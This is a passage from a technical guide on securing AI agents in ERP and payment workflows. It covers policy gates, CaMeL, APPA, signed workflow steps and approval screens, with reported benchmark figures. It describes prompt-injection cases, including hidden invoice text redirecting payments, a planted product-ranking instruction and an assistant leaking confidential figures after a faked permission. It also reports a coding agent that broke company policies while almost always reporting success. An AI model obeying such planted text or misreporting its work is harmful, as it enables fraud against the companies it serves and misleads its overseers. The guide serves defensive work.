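| Change an employee's salary or bank account | Release the payroll run | Inflating or diverting wages |
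| Post an adjustment journal | Approve that journal | Hiding a loss |
| Approve invoices | Label past invoices for the fraud model | Teaching the model to pass one's own frauds |
| Build an agent | Grant the agent its permissions | Creating a helper for any of these frauds |

To enforce separation of duties, the ERP system has to treat an agent's action as an action by the person it works for. If the system only compares account names, a clerk could change a supplier's bank account and then have an agent release the payment, because the log would show two different names. The system can link both steps to the clerk only if the log records who the agent was working for.

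*ContextNest* (2026) applies a comparable rule to documents that AI systems may read, barring anyone from approving a version they wrote. The server enforces this rule, and ERP systems need the same arrangement because many agents send requests directly to the server and never open the screen where a warning would appear.

Two agents with separate accounts may still not count as two independent parties. If a planted instruction misleads a model 10% of the time, two unrelated checks would both fail in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. But if both agents use the same model and read the same invoice, text that misleads one will probably mislead the other. In the worst case, they always fail together, so both checks fail 10% of the time.

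Sharing a context is even worse. If the approving agent reads the first agent's notes, it may find a statement that somebody has already verified the account, along with the hidden instruction.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifying which agents share a model, training data or prompt style, and considering whether to vary these, especially if one agent verifies another. Different models should fail together less often on planted instructions, but they do not protect against a false claim in an invoice. The verifying agent therefore still needs information that the sender did not supply.

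Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money* recommends checking payee, amount and timing outside the agent and its workflow, so that a manipulated agent can't approve the instruction it acted on. Eftsure sells such checks, but the advice follows from ordinary segregation of duties.

Agents can also share a login secret. In Microsoft's identity service for agents, each agent has its own permissions, but a template called a blueprint holds the credentials for all the agents based on it. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) warns that an attacker who gets the blueprint's credentials may be able to act as any of those agents. An agent that edits supplier records and one that releases payments should therefore have different blueprints. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) calls for a separate identity for each running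 copy of an agent that can move assets. The log can then show which copy acted, but two copies of one agent still count as the same agent for segregation of duties.

### Limits inside the database

Limits in the database still apply when a model writes a faulty query or an attacker controls its output. Row permissions determine which records an account can read, and column permissions determine which fields. For the warehouse manager's overtime question, the database can add the missing condition to every query:

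```
CREATE POLICY own_team ON payroll
USING (manager_id = logged_in_manager())
```

The manager's number has to come from the login, never from the model. If all requests arrive through one shared service account, row permissions therefore work only if the software passes on the user's identity in a form the database can trust.

Limits on which records a user can read can make an answer wrong without causing an error. If a manager who can read only their own team's records asks for the company's total overtime, the database leaves out the other rows, and the model may present the team's total as the company's. The software should display which records a total covers.

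A search index has to carry a copy of its source files' access rules, and that copy can be out of date. Checking the original file's rules whenever someone asks a question avoids this problem but makes every answer slower. Strict rules also block people who should have access. An SAP support note describes users of its process-management software whose assistant refused to use any company data because an administrator had not created a required user group.

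Bank and tax numbers can often stay out of the model's context entirely. Masking shows only part of a number, such as the last four digits. This is enough for a clerk to recognise an account but not to compare two accounts reliably. Tokenisation replaces the whole number with a random stand-in, and a separate service keeps the list that connects the two. If the same account always gets the same token, an agent can still detect the change on the €48,200 invoice:

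| | Real account number | What the agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| On file | Hidden | ACCT-7Q2 |
| On the invoice | Hidden | ACCT-M94 |

If software replaces each bank account number with its own random token, an AI agent can detect that two accounts differ by comparing their tokens, without seeing either number. Ordinary code has to make the replacement before the model reads the invoice, and it may miss a number in a scan or a long free-text note. The agent also can't detect that a German supplier's new account is in another country unless the software adds the country as a separate field. Tokenising salaries would rarely make sense, because random tokens can't be added up.

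A plain hash is a poor substitute for a random token. A US Social Security number has nine digits, so an attacker who obtains the hashes can try all one billion possibilities and recover the numbers.

Assistants that only answer questions can work on a read-only replica, a copy of the database that users can't change. A planted instruction can't make the assistant alter a supplier record there, but it can still make the assistant disclose one. The copy may lag behind the live database by seconds or minutes, so an assistant might report an invoice as unpaid just after the payment run. Somebody acting on that answer could pay the invoice twice, so anything that leads to a payment should use the live data.

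Agents also shouldn't hold login credentials for the systems they use. SAP's *Agent Identity* describes a design in which an outside agent can ask about a purchase order without ever receiving a login for the ERP system, because a gateway checks the request and makes the connection itself. A manipulated agent can still misuse whatever the gateway permits, but it can't give an attacker a password to use elsewhere. The company should also use separate encryption keys for payroll and supplier data, so that one stolen key doesn't expose both.

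Separating AI components means more software has to work and answers take longer. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (2026) includes an example in which separated components exchange 27 messages to answer one question. The paper recommends separate systems where parts need different credentials or levels of trust, and allows the rest to run together.

Permissions on each source don't control what an agent can conclude from several of them. An assistant that may read calendars and departmental budgets could work out that a department is about to close, even if no record mentions it. Surapani and colleagues count this among the main unsolved problems. A company can give HR, finance and purchasing separate assistants, but then no assistant can answer a question that needs data from all three.

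### Excess access and agents that employees build

In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 74% of 228 IT and security professionals said that agents often receive more access than they need. 43% said their organisations use shared service accounts for agents, and 31% said agents work under human identities. About 68% couldn't clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. Aembit, which sells identity software for agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions.

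Teleport (2026), another seller of identity software, commissioned interviews with 205 infrastructure and security leaders. Organisations whose AI systems had excessive rights reported a 76% incident rate, against 17% for those that limited AI to what each task needed. Some of this gap may have other causes, since companies that control access carefully probably also do other things well, and companies with many AI systems have more chances for something to go wrong. The interviews covered IT infrastructure in general, so this survey, like the previous one, does not measure excessive access in ERP systems.

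Employees also build agents themselves. *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds* (Tilo, 2026) describes a September survey of more than 1,100 full-time workers by the research firm Clutch. It found that 64% had tried to build an agent, and nearly all of those had succeeded. About 49% of the builders said their agents had access to employee or HR data, and 33% said they had access to financial records. "HR data" could mean anything from phone numbers to payroll. Still, 42% said an agent had deleted or changed something it shouldn't have, and 49% said one had sent something it shouldn't have.

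An agent that an HR employee builds quickly may never appear in the company's list of agents, and it usually runs with that employee's own rights. The ERP system's row permissions and masking still apply to the agent, but they don't protect a salary list the employee has already exported to a spreadsheet. Surapani and colleagues warn that heavy approval procedures lead employees to hide such agents. They recommend making it easier to register an agent and get narrow access than to work around the procedures. For example, a company could offer employees a ready-made connection that reads only their own team's records and can draft messages but not send them.

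## Fixed rules between the model and the payment

Even with narrow permissions, an agent that is allowed to release payments can release the wrong one with a valid login. It is safer to assume that someone will eventually deceive the model, and to have ordinary code determine which of the model's proposed actions run.

Code of this kind forms a policy gate. It sits outside the model, receives each proposed tool call and permits or refuses it by fixed rules. For the €48,200 invoice, a gate might work like this:

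```
proposed:  pay supplier 10387, €48,200, to ACCT-M94
rule:      account must match the supplier master record
on file:   ACCT-7Q2
result:    refused
```

The rule compares two values, so it makes no difference how convincing the invoice was. Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*, using Llama3-8B, a small open model, and an automated search for text that misleads it. Without a defence, 84% of the attacks succeeded. With a gate in place, the model still called the attacker's tool in 76% of cases, but the gate rejected all of those calls.

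The same team sorted 30 earlier defences and found that only six, including CaMeL and Progent, impose limits that hold whatever the model produces. The other 24, such as filters and extra training, just make an attack less likely to succeed.

### Planning before reading the invoice

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any outside text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL divides the work. A privileged model sees only the trusted request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads the outside text, but it has no tools and can only return values such as a name or an amount. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan and makes all the tool calls.

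For invoice entry, the plan might look like this:

```
pdf    = get_attachment(email=88213)
fields = read(pdf, [order_number, amount, account])
order  = get_order(fields.order_number)
draft  = create_draft(order, fields.amount)
if fields.account != order.supplier.account:
    hold(draft)
```

The quarantined model runs in the second line. If the PDF contains hidden instructions to change the supplier's bank account, the account stays the same, because the plan has no step that changes bank accounts and the model can't add one.

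Hidden text can still change the values that the quarantined model returns. As *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out, an attacker can do some damage this way even if the agent keeps to its plan. CaMeL therefore attaches provenance labels to every value, which record where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a small function that checks these labels. Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule for transfers, which in simplified form is:

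send_money ⇒ not (recipient tainted or amount tainted)

A value is tainted if it comes from an untrusted source or if the software calculated it from a tainted value. A strict ban on tainted values in payments would block every supplier invoice, since the amount always comes from the supplier. A company could accept the amount once the three-way match has confirmed it. The match doesn't confirm the account number, which should therefore come only from the supplier master record.

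The plan's branches also need to be written carefully. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that outside data can determine which branch of a plan runs, although it can't create a new one. In the plan above, an invoice can at most cause a hold or avoid one. If the plan also said "if the invoice announces a new account, update the supplier", an attacker could trigger that update by sending an invoice that announces one.

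Strict rules also block legitimate work. Nikolaou and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks without any attack, and both CaMeL and their own extension of it blocked six of them, probably because many of the tasks ask the agent to pay an account named in a file. An ERP payment run doesn't take the account from a file, so the same rule would mostly interfere with changes to bank details, which a company wants to stop and check anyway. Strict rules may therefore disrupt invoice entry much less than they did Choi and colleagues' general office tests, where CaMeL's strict mode failed at most tasks.

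CaMeL checks each tool call separately as it happens, which makes it awkward to express a rule about order, such as "nobody pays a changed account before the phone call". Its extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before anything runs. It converts the plan into a diagram of possible states, and a program called a model checker searches every path for a violation. If the program finds one, the privileged model gets a description of the problem and tries to write a better plan.

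In a simulated security team's workflow, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The gap was expected because the researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't naturally express. A plan with the right steps in the right order can still fail, for example if nobody answers a phone call it includes, so the payment gate also has to check the result of the call.

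Companies can add such a layer without retraining the model, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) considers an advantage for those using a hosted model. However, Weng and colleagues note that weaker models often fail to write a valid plan. For invoice entry, a developer could instead write the plan once and reuse it for every invoice.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control restricts where data may go, based on labels that travel with it. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, apply it to an agent's whole conversation. Their label has two parts, a set of permitted readers *R* and a trust level *t*. Whenever the agent reads something new, the software combines the two labels:

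(*R*, *t*) combined with (*R′*, *t′*) = (*R* ∩ *R′*, min(*t*, *t′*))

Only people who may read both pieces of data may read the combination, and the combination is only as trustworthy as its less trusted part. Suppose a purchasing agent starts work on a question from supplier 10387:

| What the agent reads | Permitted readers | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's purchase order | Finance, supplier 10387 | Trusted |
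| A competitor's contract | Finance | Trusted |
| A PDF from the invoice mailbox | Finance | Suspicious |

After reading the contract, the agent can't email the supplier, because the supplier is no longer among the permitted readers. If the company requires trusted data for changes to the supplier master record, the agent can't change that record after reading the PDF. The gate doesn't need to detect whether the PDF contained an instruction.

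Because the label can only become stricter, an agent that read one suspicious PDF would be unable to do any trusted work for the rest of the session. APPA (Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra) offers several ways to continue. One is a child branch, a temporary copy of the conversation that reads the PDF and returns only values in a format fixed beforehand. The format allows yes-or-no answers, numbers within limits and choices from a list, but no free text. The software then discards the branch, and the main conversation keeps its old label.

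Another way is for a person or a fixed rule to approve one exact call after checking all its values. The approval expires as soon as the call runs. It doesn't loosen the label, so the agent can't use the approval for a different account or a second payment.

APPA checks each tool call before it runs, then checks the result before the model reads it. For the first check, it calculates the label that the call would produce and applies the rules to that label. In one test case, a tool reads a confidential legal document and emails it in a single step. A gate that checked only the agent's current label would detect nothing confidential and allow the call.

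Kravchenko and colleagues recorded no successful attack in 1,320 test runs with APPA. On 20 business scenarios, such as a wire transfer that needs outside approval, agents with APPA completed 87% to 91% of the runs, depending on the model and prompt. Agents without enforced rules completed 90% to 92.5%, but 30% to 39.5% of their runs ended in a successful attack. On a public set of 24 security tasks, agents with APPA completed 64% to 77%.

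Much of this comes from giving the model ways to proceed after a block. When the team removed the suggestions for clearing a block, one model's completion rate on the business scenarios fell to 35%. Without child branches, it fell to 56.5%. The attacks still failed in both cases, so a gate that only refuses can stop attacks but leave much of the business work unfinished.

These results warrant some caution because the 1,320 runs repeat only 44 different tasks, and the team designed the 20 business scenarios to exercise APPA's own features. APPA also relies on accurate descriptions of what each tool reads and returns, and a dishonest connector developer could falsify them.

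A fixed format also doesn't guarantee that a value is correct. A child branch that reads the forged invoice could return a correctly formatted account number that belongs to the thief. The company has to decide which returned values to trust, and a supplier's new bank account number shouldn't be one of them.

### Steps signed in advance

Weng and colleagues' Neural Cryptographic Services (NCS) requires a person to authorise a workflow before it starts by signing a list of its steps. Each step is a template that names a tool, fixes some of its arguments and limits the others. The list for paying an invoice might contain a general description (*T*₁), the three-way match (*T*₂), the bank-account check (*T*₃) and the payment (*T*₄).

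Software then links the steps from last to first. Let *H* be a hash function and ∥ mean "joined to":

*B*₄ = *T*₄ ∥ 0

*B*₃ = *T*₃ ∥ *H*(*B*₄)

*B*₂ = *T*₂ ∥ *H*(*B*₃)

*B*₁ = *T*₁ ∥ *H*(*B*₂)

head = *H*(*B*₁) ∥ 4 ∥ signature

The signature covers *H*(*B*₁) and the number of steps. If anyone raises the payment limit in *T*₄, the hash of *B*₄ changes and no longer matches the one stored in *B*₃. Updating the stored hash changes *B*₃, and so on back to *B*₁, where the attacker would need the signer's private key to sign the new *H*(*B*₁).

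When the workflow runs, the gate first checks the signature on the head. It then hashes one block and compares the result with the expected value. If they match, the gate releases that step's template to the model, and the model proposes a tool call. If the call fits the template, the gate runs it and only then moves on to the next block. The model can't skip the bank-account check because the gate hasn't released the payment step yet.

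For a proposed action *a*, the condition is:

Gate(*a*) = allow only if Verify(head) = 1 and Verify(*T*ᵢ) = 1 and Satisfy(*T*ᵢ, *a*) = 1

All three parts are necessary. When the team checked only the signature on the head, lists with two swapped steps, an altered step or an extra step at the end all ran to completion. Checking the hashes detected these changes, but the team concluded that the gate must also compare each call with its template, because otherwise the agent might still carry out unverified actions.

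Satisfy can compare values in three ways. Identifiers such as account numbers must match exactly. For lists where order doesn't matter, such as recipients, the gate checks only that both contain the same entries. For invoice lines, the comparison must also count repeats, because otherwise two identical €500 lines would match a single one.

The signer must know enough in advance to write useful limits. For a known bill, the limits can be the exact payee and amount. For an invoice that hasn't arrived yet, the signer can only set conditions, such as that the account comes from the supplier master record and the amount is within 2% of the order.

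### What signed steps cost

Weng and colleagues tested NCS on AgentDojo with four models. Each cell gives the figure without NCS and then with it:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 69.4% → 0% | 83.3% → 75.0% | 55.6% → 69.4% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 69.4% → 0% | 58.3% → 58.3% | 30.6% → 50.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.4% → 8.3% | 50.0% → 44.4% | 41.7% → 33.3% |
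| GPT-5 Reasoning | 0% → 0% | 69.4% → 75.0% | 63.9% → 75.0% |

The remaining 8.3% for GPT-4o-mini comes from a test in which the attacker only wanted the agent to mention a certain hotel. NCS controls tool calls, not what the agent writes in its answer. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 36 cases per model, so a difference of a few points means little.

With another model, Kimi 2.6, both NCS and Progent stopped every attack. Progent applies rules to tool calls without signed steps, so NCS's signatures added no measurable protection in that test. The signatures matter if somebody could alter the rules or the order of the steps after a manager has approved them.

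AgentDojo's attacks usually try to make the agent call a tool the user never asked for. Payment fraud more often uses the right tool with the wrong values, so the team built 85 test cases of this kind of attack, called argument hijacking. In one, the user wants to pay an $85 bill, and the planted text is an instruction to pay $500 to somebody else. None of the attacks succeeded with NCS. Without it, they succeeded in 100% of cases on GPT-4o-mini, 51.8% on DeepSeek-Chat and 9.4% on GPT-5 Reasoning.

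GPT-5 Reasoning was less resistant than its 9.4% suggests, because it produced a usable tool call in only 12 of the 85 cases, and eight of those went to the attacker. NCS's perfect result is also less surprising than it looks, because the signed template already contained the correct payee and amount. The result shows that the comparison works when someone has entered the right values beforehand.

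TheAgentCompany is a harder benchmark that simulates office work at a software company, such as filling in employment forms. With no attack, the agent fully completed five of 30 tasks from the benchmark without NCS and four with it. Its average score for partly finished work fell from 32.8% to 26.9% with NCS. When the team planted instructions in the company's files, the unprotected agent followed them in six tasks and fully completed one. With NCS, it followed none and fully completed four.

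Checking the signature and all the hashes took less than 1.2 milliseconds, but under attack, whole tasks took about 18 times as long because the gate kept rejecting calls and the model had to plan again. An outsider who can't steal money could still slow down invoice processing by sending many manipulated PDFs to the invoice mailbox. It makes sense for the system to stop after two or three rejected calls and pass the invoice to a clerk.

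### The €48,200 invoice at the gates

Suppose the purchase order was for 100 parts at €480, or €48,000 in total, and the supplier has since raised its price to €482. The company accepts price differences of up to 2%. The forged invoice copies everything from the real one except the bank account:

| Gate | What the code compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Order 4500071 belongs to supplier 10387 | Pass |
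| Duplicate | The supplier hasn't used this invoice number before | Pass |
| Quantity | 100 parts invoiced, 100 received | Pass |
| Price | €48,200 is less than €48,000 × 1.02 = €48,960 | Pass |
| Bank account | ACCT-M94 on the invoice, ACCT-7Q2 on file | Hold |

If the real invoice had arrived first, the duplicate check would have caught the forgery. Otherwise, only the bank account gives it away.

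ERP systems can check whether an invoice price is within a set tolerance of the price ordered. In an example from Microsoft's *Three-way matching policies* with a 2% limit on unit prices, a computer mouse ordered at 40.00 and billed at 41.00 fails, while a USB drive ordered at 10.00 and billed at 10.05 passes. A company can require approval before anyone posts an invoice that failed. Otherwise, the failure is only a warning and processing can continue.

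Holding the payment is better than ignoring the number on the invoice and letting the payment run use the account on file. The supplier may really have closed its old account, and if it hasn't, the false number is a sign that somebody has broken into its email. A hold also gives nobody a reason to change the master record just to clear the mismatch.

Hidden text in the PDF wouldn't change this result. In a system like CaMeL, the plan for invoice entry contains no step that edits supplier records. APPA would give the number a low trust level and block it from the master record. With NCS, the signed payment step would accept only the account on file.

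Somebody now has to call the supplier, using a phone number that was on file before the invoice arrived. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* advises people to look up the number themselves rather than use one the possible scammer provides. An assistant shouldn't search recent emails for the number, since the attacker may have sent an email with a false number in the signature block.

If the supplier says that its account hasn't changed, the company rejects the invoice and warns the supplier about its mailbox. If the supplier confirms a new account, the clerk records the call, and the gate permits exactly one change:

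```
supplier:   10387
old:        ACCT-7Q2
new:        the account confirmed by phone
called:     number on file since 2021
valid for:  this change only
```

The gate should reject a change to bank details if the contact number on file is also new, since the attacker may have supplied it. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise Contributes To Large Scale Business Losses Nationwide* recommends verifying changes to contact information as well as to bank details.

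### Fraud that passes every gate

A supplier can overcharge within the tolerance. On a €48,000 order, it can bill up to €48,960, and every gate will pass the extra €960. If the company places the same order every month, that comes to €11,520 a year. The supplier needs only a rough idea of the limit, not hidden text or a stolen password. It can estimate the limit from the invoices the company has queried.

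Extra charges may leave even more room for overpayment. In another of Microsoft's examples, a supplier bills 4,000 for shipping instead of the agreed 3,000, and the invoice still passes because the checks cover the price of the goods but not the shipping charge.

Adding up the differences is probably more useful than lowering the tolerance, which would catch more overcharging but also stop many legitimate invoices with small price changes. Rounding errors and legitimate price changes should vary, whereas a supplier that exploits the tolerance will overcharge by close to the limit month after month. Ordinary code can calculate each supplier's total overcharge for the year and report it once it exceeds a fixed amount, say €2,000.

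Gates also fail if a dishonest employee or an intruder in the database has already put the thief's account in the supplier master record, because the forged invoice then matches it. The gate would instead hold a genuine invoice with the supplier's real account, and a careless clerk might conclude that the invoice is wrong.

Provenance labels don't help here, because the false account number does come from the master record. Signatures don't help either if the signed step is "use the account on file". Weng and colleagues leave fabricated data sources to future work.

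The company needs to compare the record with something the attacker couldn't also change, such as the bank's own list of past transfers. If the company has paid supplier 10387 at one account for six years and the next payment file lists a different one, code outside the ERP system can hold the payment until it finds a record of the phone call. The company also has to store the call records outside the ERP system, or the attacker could forge one.

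### Tasks that no plan can cover

Paying an invoice takes nearly the same steps every time. Other tasks require an agent to decide what to do next from what it has just read, so a fixed plan suits them badly. For *AgentDyn* (2026), Li, Wen and colleagues built 60 such tasks in online shopping, software projects and daily life. For example, a shop may ask the agent to log in first, or may email a code halfway through a purchase. By Li and colleagues' count, only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need this kind of replanning.

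They tested several defences, including DRIFT, which starts with a plan but can approve departures from it. These are the shares of tasks that agents completed when nobody attacked them:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 60.0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 25.0% | 13.3% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No attack succeeded against CaMeL either, but the agent completed no tasks, which made it easy to protect. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that existing benchmarks make defences look more practical than they are, because they often leave out runtime errors and other unexpected events.

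Every task in AgentDyn needs replanning, so the zero result is weak evidence about routine invoices. It matters more for exceptions, such as a partial delivery with a credit note and a disputed freight charge. A company can write separate plans for the common exceptions. For the rest, an agent can investigate freely and write a proposal, as long as it has no payment tools and a clerk starts the correction through the normal gates. Weng and colleagues set a similar boundary and exclude open-ended agents from NCS altogether.

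### Rules that exist only on the screen

A check between the model and the payment works only if the agent cannot bypass it. An agent that sends requests directly to the server or the database skips any rule enforced only by the ERP system's screens, such as a field that a clerk must fill in before saving. Other rules exist only in a policy document, and the company trusts its employees to follow them.

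An AI agent can break rules that no code enforces. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) set up a fictional company in Odoo 19, an open-source ERP system, and gave a coding agent the database credentials and a tool for running its own programs. The agent had to handle orders, purchases and staff requests under policies that appeared only in its prompt. It did well on ten easy tasks, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 80%, but broke rules as the tasks became more complex.

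One policy allowed purchases only from American suppliers. Odoo stores each supplier's country, but the agent instead looked for words such as "American" or "Northern" in the suppliers' names. In another task, the agent ignored a rule that days off had to be consecutive. Odoo rejected badly formatted entries but accepted entries that broke these rules, and the agent almost always reported success.

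The agent made these mistakes without anyone attacking it. Both models in the study date from 2025, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but Odoo would accept the same violations from them. A planted instruction could also cause the agent to produce correctly formatted entries that break company policy.

Rules that matter for payments belong in the server or the database, where they apply to every request. A developer can test this without AI by using the agent's account in a test copy of the system. The developer requests a change to a supplier's bank account without a recorded phone call. If the change goes through, only the user interface enforces the rule.

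### A valid signature on a bad decision

Gates check an action after the model has decided what to propose, so an action may satisfy every rule even if an attacker has influenced the decision. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets AI agents shop on a person's behalf, has this weakness even though the user signs three digital mandates that nobody can alter after approval. The mandates cover what the user wants, the contents of the cart and the payment.

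In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent with AP2 and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. They hid an instruction in one product's description to rank that product first. The agent did not rank it first in any of the ten trials without the instruction, but did in all ten with it, including six where the product clearly contradicted the user's wishes, for example about the brand. All the resulting mandates were still cryptographically valid.

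In another test, a malicious user claimed to be somebody else and asked for stored account details. The agent disclosed another person's data in two of ten trials, which suggests a missing permission check rather than a flaw in the mandates.

The study used one shopping request, handwritten attacks and a single older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so its percentages are weak evidence about other agents. The first test measured only the ranking, and an attentive user could have rejected the shoes before signing. But the signatures could not have prevented the bad ranking, because they come later and prove only what the user approved.

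A purchasing agent could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose three suppliers offer the 100 parts at €480, €455 and €450 per part, and hidden text in the most expensive offer leads the agent to recommend it. A manager trusts the recommendation and signs the order for €48,000. The goods arrive, the invoice matches the order and the bank account is correct, so the payment passes every gate, and the company pays €3,000 more than it needed to.

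Ordinary code can also make part of this decision. The model reads the price, quantity and delivery date from each offer, and a formula ranks the offers by total cost. A supplier that plants a false low price gains little, because the order will contain that price and the three-way match will reject a higher invoice. Quality and reliability are harder to put into a formula, so a person still has to judge them, preferably from the original offers and the company's own delivery records instead of the agent's summary.

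## Approval, monitoring, testing and legal duties

People still have to make some decisions that fixed rules can't, such as whether an invoice on hold is genuine or whether a cheap supplier is reliable. Many companies also ask an employee to confirm an agent's riskier actions. Confirmation helps only if the employee can tell when the agent is wrong, which depends largely on what the approval screen shows.

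### A wrong payee and a request to confirm

In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran four automated attack services against ten existing open-source agent applications, including a banking assistant that helps users pay bills. The team registered an invoice from a vendor called Contoso, and an attack service wrote the note on it. In one run, when a user asked for help with the bill, the assistant chose the attacker, Alice, as the payee and then asked the user to confirm. The test sent no reply, so no money moved.

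The confirmation step is weaker than this result suggests. The assistant asked for confirmation because its system prompt required it, and the note in this run contained nothing meant to stop it from asking. Nobody read the request, so the test can't show whether a user would have noticed the wrong name. A company can at least make the step reliable by enforcing it with a policy gate instead of relying on the model to ask.

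The gate should also accept an approval only if it comes from the approver's own login. In another GreyZone case, an attack service posed as an ordinary employee and asked a company assistant for figures from a confidential memo. The assistant refused until the "employee" pasted a quotation in which the project lead supposedly gave permission. The assistant then fetched the figures from another agent and posted them in the group chat.

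### What belongs on the approval screen

For the €48,200 invoice, a poor approval request would be a single sentence from the agent, saying that it has checked the invoice and everything matches. The reviewer could only agree or start an investigation from nothing. A better request looks like this:

```
action:      pay supplier 10387, €48,200
changed:     bank account, from ACCT-7Q2 to ACCT-M94
source:      image of the original invoice
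reference:   bank's records: all payments since 2020
             went to ACCT-7Q2
phone call:  none recorded
```

Ordinary code should fill in every line of the approval request. The model's summary can go underneath or be left out, because the text that misled the agent may also have shaped the summary. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) makes a similar point about accounting reviews, where reviewers need evidence they can inspect because a fluent explanation may contain unsupported claims. The reviewer also needs an independent reference to check the invoice against, because a forged invoice can look genuine.

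Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much the screen matters. In their main example, a user lets an agent send an auditor only the totals of some supplier invoices. Planted text in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice lines into the file. The request to send "report.csv" to the auditor then looks harmless, because the recipient and the tool are both permitted. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens:

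| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact action, the user's original limits and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of the last step is uncertain, since the plausible range for the difference includes zero. The volunteers came from social media and were not accountants, but they knew their job was to approve or deny requests. Even with the best screen, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe ones. When software instead blocked requests based on the same recorded history, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. Automatic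 checks should therefore run first, so that people review only the requests the checks can't settle.

### Reviewers who approve too readily

People become less careful as approval requests pile up. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers using a coding agent. Partway through, the testers saw one clearly dangerous command in place of a routine request, and only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The company was promoting that check, and the test involved programming, so the comparison may not hold for payments.

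In everyday use, Anthropic's customers approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. They may reject some plans as a matter of taste, but the gap suggests that people think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones.

Requesting approval less often doesn't necessarily make people stricter. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted seven actions nobody had requested, such as reading bank transactions. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these. Another group first set its own rules, chose "ask me" for 81% of them, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that came up. An "ask me" rule only postpones the decision, so a company should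 decide in advance what its finance agents may never do.

Expertise may not help people much in noticing a compromised AI agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with compromised agents. In one task, a hidden note in a CV biased the choice of a job candidate. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, and in some scenarios specialists did worse than others. The paper recommends warnings that interrupt the work and are easy to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected an AI system's mistakes less often when this took extra work, so rejecting an invoice should take no more clicks than approving it.

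Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when a reviewer tires. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first *C* requests and then gets worse with each further request *ℓ*:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches only half of the dangerous requests by the fiftieth request. When the software passed every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it passed on only 64% of actions. An attacker can exploit this by sending dozens of odd but harmless invoices before the false one. The formula is assumed rather than measured on real people, and Turan excludes bank fraud from the argument because such fraud eventually comes to light. Invoice fraud is similar, so a company can measure how well its reviewers perform instead of guessing.

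### Two thousand alerts for nineteen frauds

Suppose a company receives 200,000 invoices a year, of which 20 are fraudulent. Its scoring model detects 95% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest invoices:

- Real alerts: 20 × 0.95 = 19
- False alarms: 199,980 × 0.01 ≈ 2,000
- Total: about 2,019

Reviewing the alerts at ten minutes each takes about 340 hours, or roughly eight weeks of one person's time, which is manageable. The false alarms are a greater problem. There are about 105 for every fraud, so a reviewer who approved every flagged transaction without looking would be right 99% of the time.

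Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would catch only one more of the 20 frauds, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove 1,000 alerts. The reviewers matter even more, because the company stops only the frauds that both the model and the reviewers catch. If reviewers recognise half of the real frauds the model flags, the company stops 9 or 10 of the 20.

Reviewers should start with the alerts that could cost the most. The expected loss is the probability of fraud times the amount that the company could lose:

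| Alert | Probability of fraud | Amount | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting invoice without a purchase order | 4% | €31,000 | €1,240 |
| Unusual round amount | 20% | €900 | €180 |
| Repeat invoice a few days early | 2% | €300 | €6 |

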